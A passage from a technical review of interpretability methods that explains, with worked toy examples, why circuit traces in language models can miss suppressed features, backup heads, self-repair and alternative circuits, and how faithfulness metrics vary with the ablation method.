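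To distinguish these cases, the analyst can add the silent feature to the graph as a target and calculate its incoming edges, which takes only one more backward pass. If its inputs are +3 and −4, as for b, something suppressed it. If they are +0.2 and −0.1, it was hardly excited at all. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't allow exploring a graph without a hypothesis, because someone has to choose the feature first.

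The added feature's outgoing edges are also all zero, because its activation is zero. In the small network, b's edge to y is 0 × (−2) = 0, so a pruning method based on influence would delete b. The analyst has to exempt b from pruning and substitute an activation from another run. With b at 3, the edge would be −6, which is the effect that a prevented.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search that needs less guesswork: ablate active features and look for silent ones that are only "one ablation away" from becoming active. In the local replacement model, an approximate test needs only the edges. A silent feature qualifies if

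pre-activation − edge from one source > threshold

For b, this is −1 − (−4) = 3, which is above the threshold of 0, so removing a would activate b. The test covers only direct edges and ignores how other features and attention heads would respond, so the analyst should confirm promising cases by running the original model.

The full search takes a lot of compute. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt would need about 4,700 ablations, each followed by a check for newly active features. Many of those features would not affect the answer, so the search also has to estimate what each one would do to the output. Filtering global weights by co-activation cannot replace this search because it discards the connections through which one feature always silences another.

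The search also fails when suppression is redundant. If a second unit identical to a also inhibits b, then b's input is 3 − 8 = −5. Removing either unit raises the input only to −1, so b stays silent. Removing both activates b, but testing every pair of 4,700 features would take about 11 million runs. Gemma's evidence carriers suggest that even testing pairs may not be enough. If a gate were completely silent because hundreds of thousands of features each suppressed it slightly, removing one or two of them would leave it silent.

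## When path signs determine the sign of a causal effect

An ablation experiment can miss a suppressor that has many duplicates, but the weights still show the sign of each suppressor's connection. In some networks, these signs are enough to tell an analyst whether raising one unit can raise or lower another, without any activations or ablations. The argument has four steps:

1. Every connection has a fixed sign. If the sign is positive, raising the source never lowers the target, whatever the target's other inputs are. If it is negative, raising the source never raises the target.
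2. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its connections.
3. All paths from the source to the target have the same sign.
4. Raising the source therefore moves the target in the direction of that sign or leaves it unchanged.

The conclusion follows because all the changes that reach a unit between the source and the target move it in the same direction. If two paths from the source reached the same unit with opposite signs, extending both along one route to the target would produce two complete paths with opposite signs, which step 3 rules out. Each outgoing connection then passes on the unit's change, keeping its sign if the connection is positive and reversing it if the connection is negative.

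*Signed directed acyclic graphs for causal inference* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2010) gives formal rules for this kind of reasoning. It adds signs to causal diagrams, whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. *Causal Diagrams* explains to epidemiologists that arrows without signs show that one variable affects another, but not whether the effect is positive or negative.

A companion paper, VanderWeele and Robins (2009), *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, defines step 1 exactly. Each variable Y is a function of its direct causes and a chance term:

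Y = f(A, other direct causes, chance)

A has a positive monotonic effect on Y if raising A never lowers Y, whatever the fixed values of the other direct causes and the chance term. A weaker version requires that raising A never lowers the probability that Y exceeds any given level. A drug that cures three patients in ten and harms one in ten could satisfy the weaker version but not the stronger one. In a neural network that runs without randomness, the two versions are equivalent.

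### Multiplying and adding signs

Wellman (1990), in *Graphical inference in qualitative probabilistic networks*, applies similar reasoning to networks that record the direction of each influence instead of exact probabilities. A question mark stands for an influence whose direction is unknown or depends on other variables. Signs multiply along a path:

| × | + | 0 | − | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
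| **+** | + | 0 | − | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **−** | − | 0 | + | ? |
| **?** | ? | 0 | ? | ? |

They add across paths:

| + | + | 0 | − | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | + | ? | ? |
| **0** | + | 0 | − | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The important case is a positive influence added to a negative one. The sign of the sum is undetermined because it depends on which influence is larger, which can't be known from the signs alone.

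The small network with three paths has a = ReLU(2x), b = ReLU(3x − a) and y = 4a − 2b. ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so every connection has the sign of its weight. The direct path from a to y is positive, and so is the path through b, because it has two negative connections. Raising a can therefore never lower y, regardless of which gates open or close.

This conclusion still holds when the weight from a to b is −2 and b is silent. In that case, removing a lowers y by 14, but the trace of active units missed 6 of that because the path through b carried no signal. The sign calculation includes that path whether or not b is active, although it doesn't measure how much the path matters.

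The path signs don't determine the sign of x's effect on y, because x has two positive paths to y and one negative path. At x = 1 the paths contribute +8, +4 and −6, which total +6, so raising x raises y. If the weight from b to y changes from −2 to −10, they contribute +8, +20 and −30, which total −2, so raising x lowers y. Every connection has the same sign in both networks, so no rule that uses only signs could correctly predict the direction of the effect in both.

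One refinement restores some of the information about magnitude that signs leave out. It marks each influence as strong or weak, so that a strong positive influence outweighs a weak negative one. Passing signs through a diagram is fast, but VanderWeele and Robins note in their survey of earlier work that checking whether a network is monotone can be extremely hard in the worst case.

### Which steps hold in a neural network

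Sigmoid and tanh units, like ReLU units, never lower their output when their input rises. In a network built from these units, each connection between two neurons satisfies step 1.

Most language models contain operations whose output can either rise or fall when an input rises. GELU dips below zero for negative inputs, so raising its input can lower its output slightly. Products can cause much larger reversals. If a model multiplies two computed numbers p and q, raising p by 1 adds 5 to the result when q is 5 and subtracts 5 when q is −5. Attention scores and the gated MLP layers of many recent models contain such products.

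Normalisation also makes the sign of an influence depend on the input. Raising the 4 in the vector (3, 4) lowers the first output, because it makes the vector longer. In (3, −4), raising the −4 to −3 makes the vector shorter, so the first output increases from 0.6 to 0.71.

Whether a connection has a sign also depends on which units the analyst treats as nodes. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 2) rises until x reaches 2 and then falls. If the two ReLUs are separate nodes, every connection has a sign, and the two paths from x to f have opposite signs. If the analyst draws a single arrow from x to f, that arrow has no sign. An edge in an attribution graph often resembles the single arrow, because it combines several routes through attention heads and can change sign between prompts. Multiplying the signs of such edges describes the frozen model on one prompt and does not satisfy step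 1.

Even where every connection has a fixed sign, the paths rarely all have the same sign. If ten hidden units lie between a source and a target, and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all ten paths have the same sign is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%. With 128 hidden units, it is about 1 in 10³⁸. Trained weights are not random, but the neuron that Liu and colleagues studied in their digit network had 16,384 paths to one logit, and the positive and negative paths both had large totals.

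Softmax adds further opposing paths at the output, because raising a token's logit raises that token's probability and lowers every other token's. A component that raises many logits, including the target's, therefore has a positive path to the target's probability through the target's logit and negative paths through the others. If the component raises the target's logit more than any other, the target's probability must rise, since only the differences between logits matter and the change is equivalent to lowering all the other logits. If it raises another token's logit more than the target's, the sign depends on the sizes of the changes and on the probabilities beforehand.

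### When A affects B and B affects C

Most causal experiments on neural networks rely on the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. In its simplest form, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have occurred without the cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) shows why this dependence is not always transitive, so finding that A affects B and that B affects C does not establish that A affects C.

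Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker sees it and ducks, and the hiker survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. A small gate has the same structure:

duck = boulder

harm = ReLU(boulder − duck)

With the boulder at 1, duck is 1 and harm is 0. Setting duck to 0 while the boulder stays at 1 raises harm to 1, so ducking prevents harm. Setting the boulder to 0 also sets duck to 0, and harm stays at 0. The boulder has a positive direct path to harm and a negative path through ducking, and the two cancel. The sign tables correctly give a question mark for the boulder's total effect.

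A chain can also fail without any cancellation. Let B = 3 + A and C = min(B, 2), where A is an activation that cannot be negative. With A at 1, B is 4 and C is 2. Removing A lowers B to 3 but leaves C at 2, even though removing B lowers C to 0. The only path is positive, and step 4 still holds because it allows the target to stay unchanged. When path signs agree, the effect cannot have the opposite sign, but it can be zero.

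Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that C depends on A when B depends on A and C depends on B. Some value of A must be able to produce each value that B can take, and B must lie on every path from A to C. The boulder gate violates the second condition because the boulder also acts directly. The gate with the minimum violates the first because no allowed value of A can lower B to 0. Mueller expects both conditions to fail for most neurons, heads and sparse features, since each receives many inputs and many routes bypass it. The entire residual stream at the end of a layer is more plausible as a bottleneck, but too large to interpret as one variable.

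This creates a problem for circuit searches that keep a component only if changing it changes the output. Earlier researchers had traced how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists, and their circuit contained a succession feature with no incoming edges. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the output. In the new graph, features for particular numbers fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The original search had discarded these earlier steps, which explain how the model builds the succession feature.

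The new graph also contained features that respond to numbers in citations, probably because the examples included many citations. Keeping every local influence would fill a circuit with details like these. Mueller recommends using more varied examples and treating each edge as a claim only about the two nodes it connects.

### Two sufficient causes

In another classic example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one throw leaves the bottle broken, so neither throw counts as a cause under the simple counterfactual test. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, one cause prevents a backup from acting. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's rock passes through empty air, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown.

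Two gates show the difference. In both of them, a₁ and a₂ start at 1.

| Units set to 0 | Overdetermination: y = min(a₁ + a₂, 1) | Preemption: y = a₁ + 0.7 × ReLU(a₂ − a₁) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| a₁ | 1 | 0.7 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ablating one unit at a time detects no effects in the overdetermined gate. In the preemption gate, it detects a₁, with an effect of only −0.3, but misses the backup a₂. Once a₁ is removed, removing a₂ as well lowers y from 0.7 to 0, which reveals the backup.

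The two gates also differ in their path signs. Both inputs of the overdetermined gate have only positive influence on y, so the signs reveal two positive contributions that single ablations miss. In the preemption gate, a₁ raises y directly and lowers it by suppressing the backup, so path signs alone don't determine the sign of its total effect. If the backup's weight were 1.2 instead of 0.7, removing a₁ would raise y to 1.2, even though a₁ was the only unit contributing to y.

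One objection is that these are all-or-nothing examples, while the effects in a neural network vary continuously. Mueller replies that the problem remains in a weaker form. Suppose y is the logistic sigmoid of 6a₁ + 6a₂ − 4. With both inputs on, y is almost exactly 1. Removing one lowers it by 0.12, and removing both lowers it by 0.98. Each input has a measurable effect, but a search with a cutoff of 0.2 would discard both.

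Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so an experiment can measure the difference each component makes. Preemption has better support, because backup heads are an example. Testing all combinations of components would find both patterns but would take far too many runs. As an improvement that takes fewer runs, Mueller suggests ablating components when they are active and also activating them when they are not.

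### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses this advice to classify connections as AND, OR or ADDER gates. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, as in the overdetermined gate above. In an ADDER gate, the inputs contribute independently.

The classification compares noising, which corrupts one normal activation, with denoising, which restores one corrupted activation. With two inputs that are either 1 or 0, the gates respond as follows:

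| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND: min(a₁, a₂) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR: min(a₁ + a₂, 1) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER: a₁ + a₂ | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Chen and colleagues therefore search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes weak ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the procedure mislabels them as AND.

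This explains how a circuit can reproduce a model's output and still be incomplete. To match the output with as few edges as possible, a circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. If the analyst then removes that OR edge, the circuit predicts that the behaviour will disappear, but the model continues to use the other branch. To disable the behaviour with as few edges as possible, the analyst must remove every OR and ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate. Most search methods use noising, so they tend to find circuits that match the output but lack some of the alternative branches. Methods based on gradient estimates do worst, because under noising they miss the edges of OR gates entirely.

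Chen and colleagues tested the labels in GPT-2 small on the task with two names, where the model has backup heads. They removed one or two edges into the same component and measured how far the output probabilities moved. Removing two edges moved them about as much as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, partly because the procedure selects OR edges that noising did not find important. They report that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect different functions that the task needs.

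These three gates don't cover inhibition. Consider y = ReLU(a₁ − a₂), where a₂ keeps y at zero. Noising a₂ raises y from 0 to 1, and noising a₁ changes nothing. Denoising a₁ also raises y from 0 to 1, and denoising a₂ changes nothing. The procedure would label the connection from a₂ as AND and the one from a₁ as OR, although a₂ suppresses y and a₁ excites it. An analyst who uses these labels in a signed trace still has to record the direction of every change.

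### Self-repair after an ablation

Preemption is common enough in language models to have its own name, self-repair, which covers backup heads and any other later components that make up for part of an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If self-repair were 0.7, removing the head would raise the logit by 0.2, even though its direct contribution is positive.

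*The Hydra Effect* studies a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as Chinchilla. The researchers ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a named athlete plays, by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected an ablation to do at least as much damage as the loss of the layer's direct contribution, because it might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it did less damage. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more to the answer.

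Self-repair can happen because a backup that did little before takes over, or because a later layer was cancelling part of the removed component's output and now has less to cancel. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 1. A backup may have risen from 0 to +2, or an MLP layer may have gone from −2 to 0. The direct and total effects are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to look at the later layer's contribution before the ablation to distinguish them. Copy suppression produces the second pattern in attention heads.

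Both mechanisms appeared in the 7-billion-parameter model. When the researchers removed attention from earlier layers, much of the response came from other attention layers. When they removed it from layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit and now lowered it less. The direct effect of attention at layer 23 explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

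Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. It is unclear why a model would learn to withstand damage that it never meets in normal use. The researchers speculate that training may occasionally break a component, which would give networks with backups an advantage.

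### Single heads and the role of normalisation

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and a set of factual prompts covers only a small part of the text a model processes. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed one attention head at a time, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text and models from several families. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect that did not clearly correlate with the result of removing it.

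Part of the repair involves no later head or neuron. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head changes this number to S′, and the effect on the correct token's logit, if no other component responds, is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

A head with a large direct effect usually writes in a direction similar to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. S/S′ is then greater than 1, and normalisation scales up everything that remains. Suppose the original logit is 15 and the head contributed 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so normalisation alone offsets more than half the loss. If S/S′ is 1.04, the change is 0.6 − 0.52 = +0.08, so removing a helpful head raises the correct logit.

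A logit difference is less vulnerable to this reversal, because the gap between two logits is usually smaller than the logit itself. If the correct token's logit exceeds its rival's by 4 and the head contributed 0.5 of that gap, a ratio of 1.04 gives a new gap of 1.04 × (4 − 0.5) = 3.64, which is still a decrease, as expected from the head's direct contribution.

The effect depends on what replaces the head's output. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output on other text, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens. This rose to 99% with the head's average output and 100% with zero. Zero-ablating a last-layer head in the same model sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. No other component reads that head's output, so normalisation must have caused the reversal.

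Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. They attribute another part to MLP neurons that had been erasing the head's output. A few neurons account for most of this second part on any one prompt, but which neurons these are varies by prompt, so an analyst can't list them once and correct for them everywhere.

A negative self-repair value is also ambiguous. Removing a head with a direct effect of −0.5 might raise the logit by only 0.2, because the components that had been counteracting the head now push the logit up less. By the definition above, the head's self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Self-repair can also be negative for a helpful head if removing it disrupts later components and the logit falls by more than the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda treat that case as breakage rather than repair, and the analyst needs the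 sign of the direct effect to tell the two apart.

### Corrections without an ablation

Later layers also counteract earlier ones in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 tokens of text to compare the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is negative when two vectors point in partly opposite directions. In five of the seven model families tested, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

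If two adjacent layers add vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of −0.2, the later vector cancels a fifth of the earlier one. At −0.4, it cancels two fifths. Direct logit attribution counts the earlier layer's full output and assigns the later layer a separate negative contribution. The sum is correct, but the earlier layer's share overstates how much of its output remains.

A negative similarity could arise if the two layers tended to write opposite vectors without either depending on the other. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing the earlier layer should therefore also remove much of the correction, and an experimenter would measure that as self-repair even though no backup had taken over.

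In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer almost completely cancelled one set of directions and reinforced a smaller set. A connection between two whole layers therefore has no single sign, so an analyst has to examine the sign for particular features. The researchers interpret the pattern as earlier layers adding candidate features and later layers removing those that don't fit the context. In support of this, corrections were more frequent on tokens whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, such as numbers and line breaks, and later in long documents.

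In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of pretraining, had begun to appear by 21%, and grew stronger after that. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the evidence about circuits and backup heads comes from GPT-2 small, so it may understate how often adjacent layers oppose each other in more recent models.

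## Testing whether a traced circuit is the mechanism the model uses

An analyst who presents a traced circuit may be claiming that its contributions add up to the output, that it predicts the results of interventions, or that it describes the steps the model takes. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs its own evidence.

The contributions in a trace can sum exactly to the output and still fail to predict the effect of an intervention. In the small network where unit a keeps unit b inactive, the trace attributed the whole output of 8 to a, but removing a lowered the output by 14.

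A circuit can also predict many interventions correctly but get the steps wrong. Suppose a model computes b = a and then c = 2b, while the analyst's circuit leaves out b and computes c = 2a. Changing a has the same effect on c in both, so no experiment on a alone can distinguish them. Setting b to 0 while a stays at 1 lowers the model's c from 2 to 0, but the analyst's circuit still gives 2.

Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as how similarly their local replacement model and the original model respond to perturbations. They warn that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might compute a different function on other inputs.

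### Perturbation tests of attribution graphs

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, they first choose a range of layers. They calculate what each MLP in that range would output with the changed feature, hold those outputs fixed, and let the later layers respond. Otherwise, if a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3 would have copied part of the change from layer 2 anyway, that part would be counted twice.

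In one test, researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The Spearman correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This correlation compares rankings, and 1 means the rankings are identical. The graphs are therefore fairly good at showing which features affect which others.

The test does not check signs. Influence scores are unsigned, so Ameisen and colleagues also took the absolute value of each measured effect. If a graph predicted changes of +3, −2 and +1 and the real changes were −3, +2 and −1, the correlation would be 1 even though every sign was wrong. They also divided each effect by the target's original activation, so the test leaves out features whose original activation is zero.

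Their comparison of influence with effects on the output has the same limitation. Influence predicted the effect of an ablation better than direct edges or activations did, but they measured that effect with KL divergence, which is never negative.

Another test applied the same perturbations to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the resulting changes. One layer after the perturbation, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, even a perfectly scaled prediction would have an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error comes from the replacement model's change having the wrong direction rather than the wrong size.

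The cosine can also be high when a predicted change has the wrong sign. If the predicted changes in two quantities are +3 and +1 and the real changes are +3 and −1, the cosine is 0.8.

The errors grew over later layers. The direction of the predicted change gradually became less accurate, while its size could become completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size goes wrong because the local replacement model freezes the normalisation that would otherwise limit it. Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs better, so this is evidence that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

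Experiments on a single direct edge are even less informative, because they are almost certain to succeed. With attention frozen, the edge from feature A to feature B is a linear calculation, and the intervention repeats that calculation. Ameisen and colleagues note that success is guaranteed if the intervention ends at the layer where B reads the residual stream. If a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C and C raising a token's logit, suppressing A will automatically lower B, so the experiment tests only whether C and the logit also fall.

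### Steering to negative multiples

Setting a feature to zero often changes the output very little, so Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply its activation by a negative number. With a factor M, an edge that originally contributed E to its target now contributes M × E:

predicted change in the target's input = (M − 1) × E

For an edge of +2, the predicted change is −2 under ablation (M = 0), −4 at a factor of −1, and −12 at a factor of −5. In the acronym example, suppressing the single feature that promotes an A in the second position had only a minor effect at −1 but a visible one at −5.

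They think such large factors are necessary because the features they change carry only part of the mechanism. Suppose the model's signal for "Digital" has a strength of 6, and the known features supply 2 of it. Setting them to zero leaves 4. Multiplying them by −2 changes their contribution from +2 to −4, which cancels the other 4 and brings the signal to zero.

Multiplying a feature's activation by a negative factor may put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. A transcoder feature cannot have a negative activation, and the reversed vector may activate units that detect the opposite direction. For example, if y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and x = 2, ablating x lowers y from 2 to 0, but multiplying x by −1 leaves y at 2, and multiplying it by −2 raises y to 4. A steering effect therefore may not have the same sign as an ablation effect.

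Ameisen and colleagues also tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect, and they usually changed whole groups of features. They describe this validation as very coarse. It supports the claim that a group of features can push the output in the expected direction, but it is much weaker evidence for any single edge, because picking the largest of several effects tends to overestimate it.

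### How an accurate replacement can skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every layer's output and still leave out a step. This small network has two layers and four inputs, p, q, r and s, each either +1 or −1:

e = ReLU(p − q − 1) and f = ReLU(q − p − 1)

g = ReLU(r − s − 1) and h = ReLU(s − r − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If p and q differ, either e or f is 1. If r and s differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer's unit, i, is 1 only when both pairs differ.

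Features in the transcoder's first layer can write directly to the second layer's output, so they can produce i without e, f, g or h. For example, ReLU((p − q) + (r − s) − 3) is 1 when p and r are +1 and q and s are −1, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Three similar features cover the other cases where p differs from q and r differs from s, and the four together reproduce i on every input. A graph built from these features has no path from e to i, but in the real network, setting e to 0 on the example input lowers i from 1 to 0.

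Researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on this network and found that it learned such a shortcut under enough sparsity pressure. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer feature. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can't contribute to the reconstruction of later layers, kept the intermediate step.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. For each feature, it depends on the tanh of the length of the feature's concatenated output vectors. With every constant and activation set to 1, a feature with one output vector of length 1 has a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76. Adding a second output vector of the same length raises the penalty to tanh(√2) = 0.89, an increase of 0.13. Using a separate feature for the later layer would add another 0.76.

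The shortcut describes the function correctly, but it skips steps in how this network computes it. The network uses two steps, even though a one-layer network could compute the same function. Some critics care about skipped steps only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and here they do. With p = 2, q = −1, and r and s both 1, the network gives e = 2 and i = 1, while all four shortcut features give 0.

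A more serious objection is that a transcoder can easily memorise 16 inputs, but a language model's inputs are far too varied for a complete lookup table. The evidence from language models is suggestive. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it came from features across the model.

The two kinds of graph also differed on how Gemma completes a phrase from a standard software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed the answer to "selling". Suppressing them had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which looked like pure memorisation. The steering result supports the per-layer graph on this point, but this particular cross-layer transcoder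 may have failed to learn the verb features. Nobody knows the model's true mechanism well enough to rule out memorisation.

### The greater-than circuit

Researchers can also compare a traced circuit with a partly known mechanism in a trained model. Michael Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one about a war that began in 1711. They found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the first date and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes using a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features to search for this mechanism.

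The researchers selected influential features from the graph for 1711, then varied the first year and measured how much each feature promoted every possible second year. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promoted years above 12, especially those above 60, largely regardless of the first year. For example, it could promote "62" even when the first year was 1790. Another feature, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers and suppressed large ones.

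The signs in the 1711 graph can all be correct for that prompt even if the graph doesn't describe a general comparison of two numbers. Many narrow features, like the one active only for first years near 1711, might together produce such a comparison, but a single graph doesn't show this. Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs execution traces rather than general algorithms, and think the narrow features probably result from how sparse transcoders are trained.

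The comparison does not prove the transcoder wrong, because Hanna and colleagues selected their neurons using many prompts, while Goodfire used one. Combining graphs from many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Goodfire also found features whose measured effects on years did not match the role suggested by their strongest examples in ordinary text, so labels based on such examples are not enough to establish what a feature does in the circuit.

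### When several circuits pass the same tests

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternative circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

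In the first of two searches, they started from the network, ran every possible subgraph as a separate network, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate consistent with the neurons feeding it. For example, a neuron with activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs can be an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.5, or an AND gate if it is 1.5. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

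Researchers started from a proposed algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate values. They tested each match by swapping an intermediate value from one input into a run on another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. They considered only two candidate algorithms but found 159 smallest possible matches that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

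Such alternatives can differ in where they use inhibition. A network could compute XOR by checking that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, in which case the value of "A and B" inhibits the output. It could also check whether either "A and not B" or "B and not A" is true, in which case both intermediate values excite the output. If both algorithms passed all the tests on a network, an analyst couldn't tell whether its mechanism relied on inhibition at the last step.

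As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate how many fundamentally different explanations exist, because circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. XOR also has only four basic inputs, which place few constraints on the circuit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, so networks that perform more tasks may allow fewer alternative explanations. However, the number stopped falling significantly after four gates.

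Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from their small networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale has to show why. They also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to change an output, but it doesn't help an analyst who claims that one feature inhibits another.

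In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one possible explanation. They suggest stricter tests that also require a causal reason for leaving components out, and tests that combine several kinds of evidence.

### Faithfulness scores and the choice of ablation

A circuit's score also depends on how the experimenter removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the GPT-2 small circuit for choosing between two names. They used its original measure:

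faithfulness = circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference

The original test gave a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated whole components or only the edges between them, whether they replaced activations with averages or with values from another prompt, and whether they ablated every token position or only those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name higher.

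The original researchers defined their circuit by its edges and token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated at that level of detail, the median score was well over 100%, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25 = 89%. Calculating a score for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

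The scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit with a reasonable average score can therefore be a poor description of what the model does on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues showed that the type of ablation can change which edges belong in a circuit. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about position. Setting that edge to zero destroys the information, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement. Three automatic search methods had previously seemed to fail on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues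 used the same kind of ablation for the search and for the reference circuit.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) sets out formal tests for three properties of an ideal circuit. The circuit should perform as well as the full model, removing it should eliminate the model's ability to do the task, and it should contain no redundant edges. The induction circuit, which copies repeated patterns, passed two of the three tests. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed the test for having no redundant edges.

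These three properties are easier to interpret together than separately, but they don't show whether the analyst has correctly labelled each edge as excitatory or inhibitory. The tests run the edges themselves and don't use the labels, so a circuit with a mislabelled edge could meet all three. Failing the removal test also does not prove that the circuit was unused, because backup components can preserve an ability after someone removes the circuit that normally produces it.

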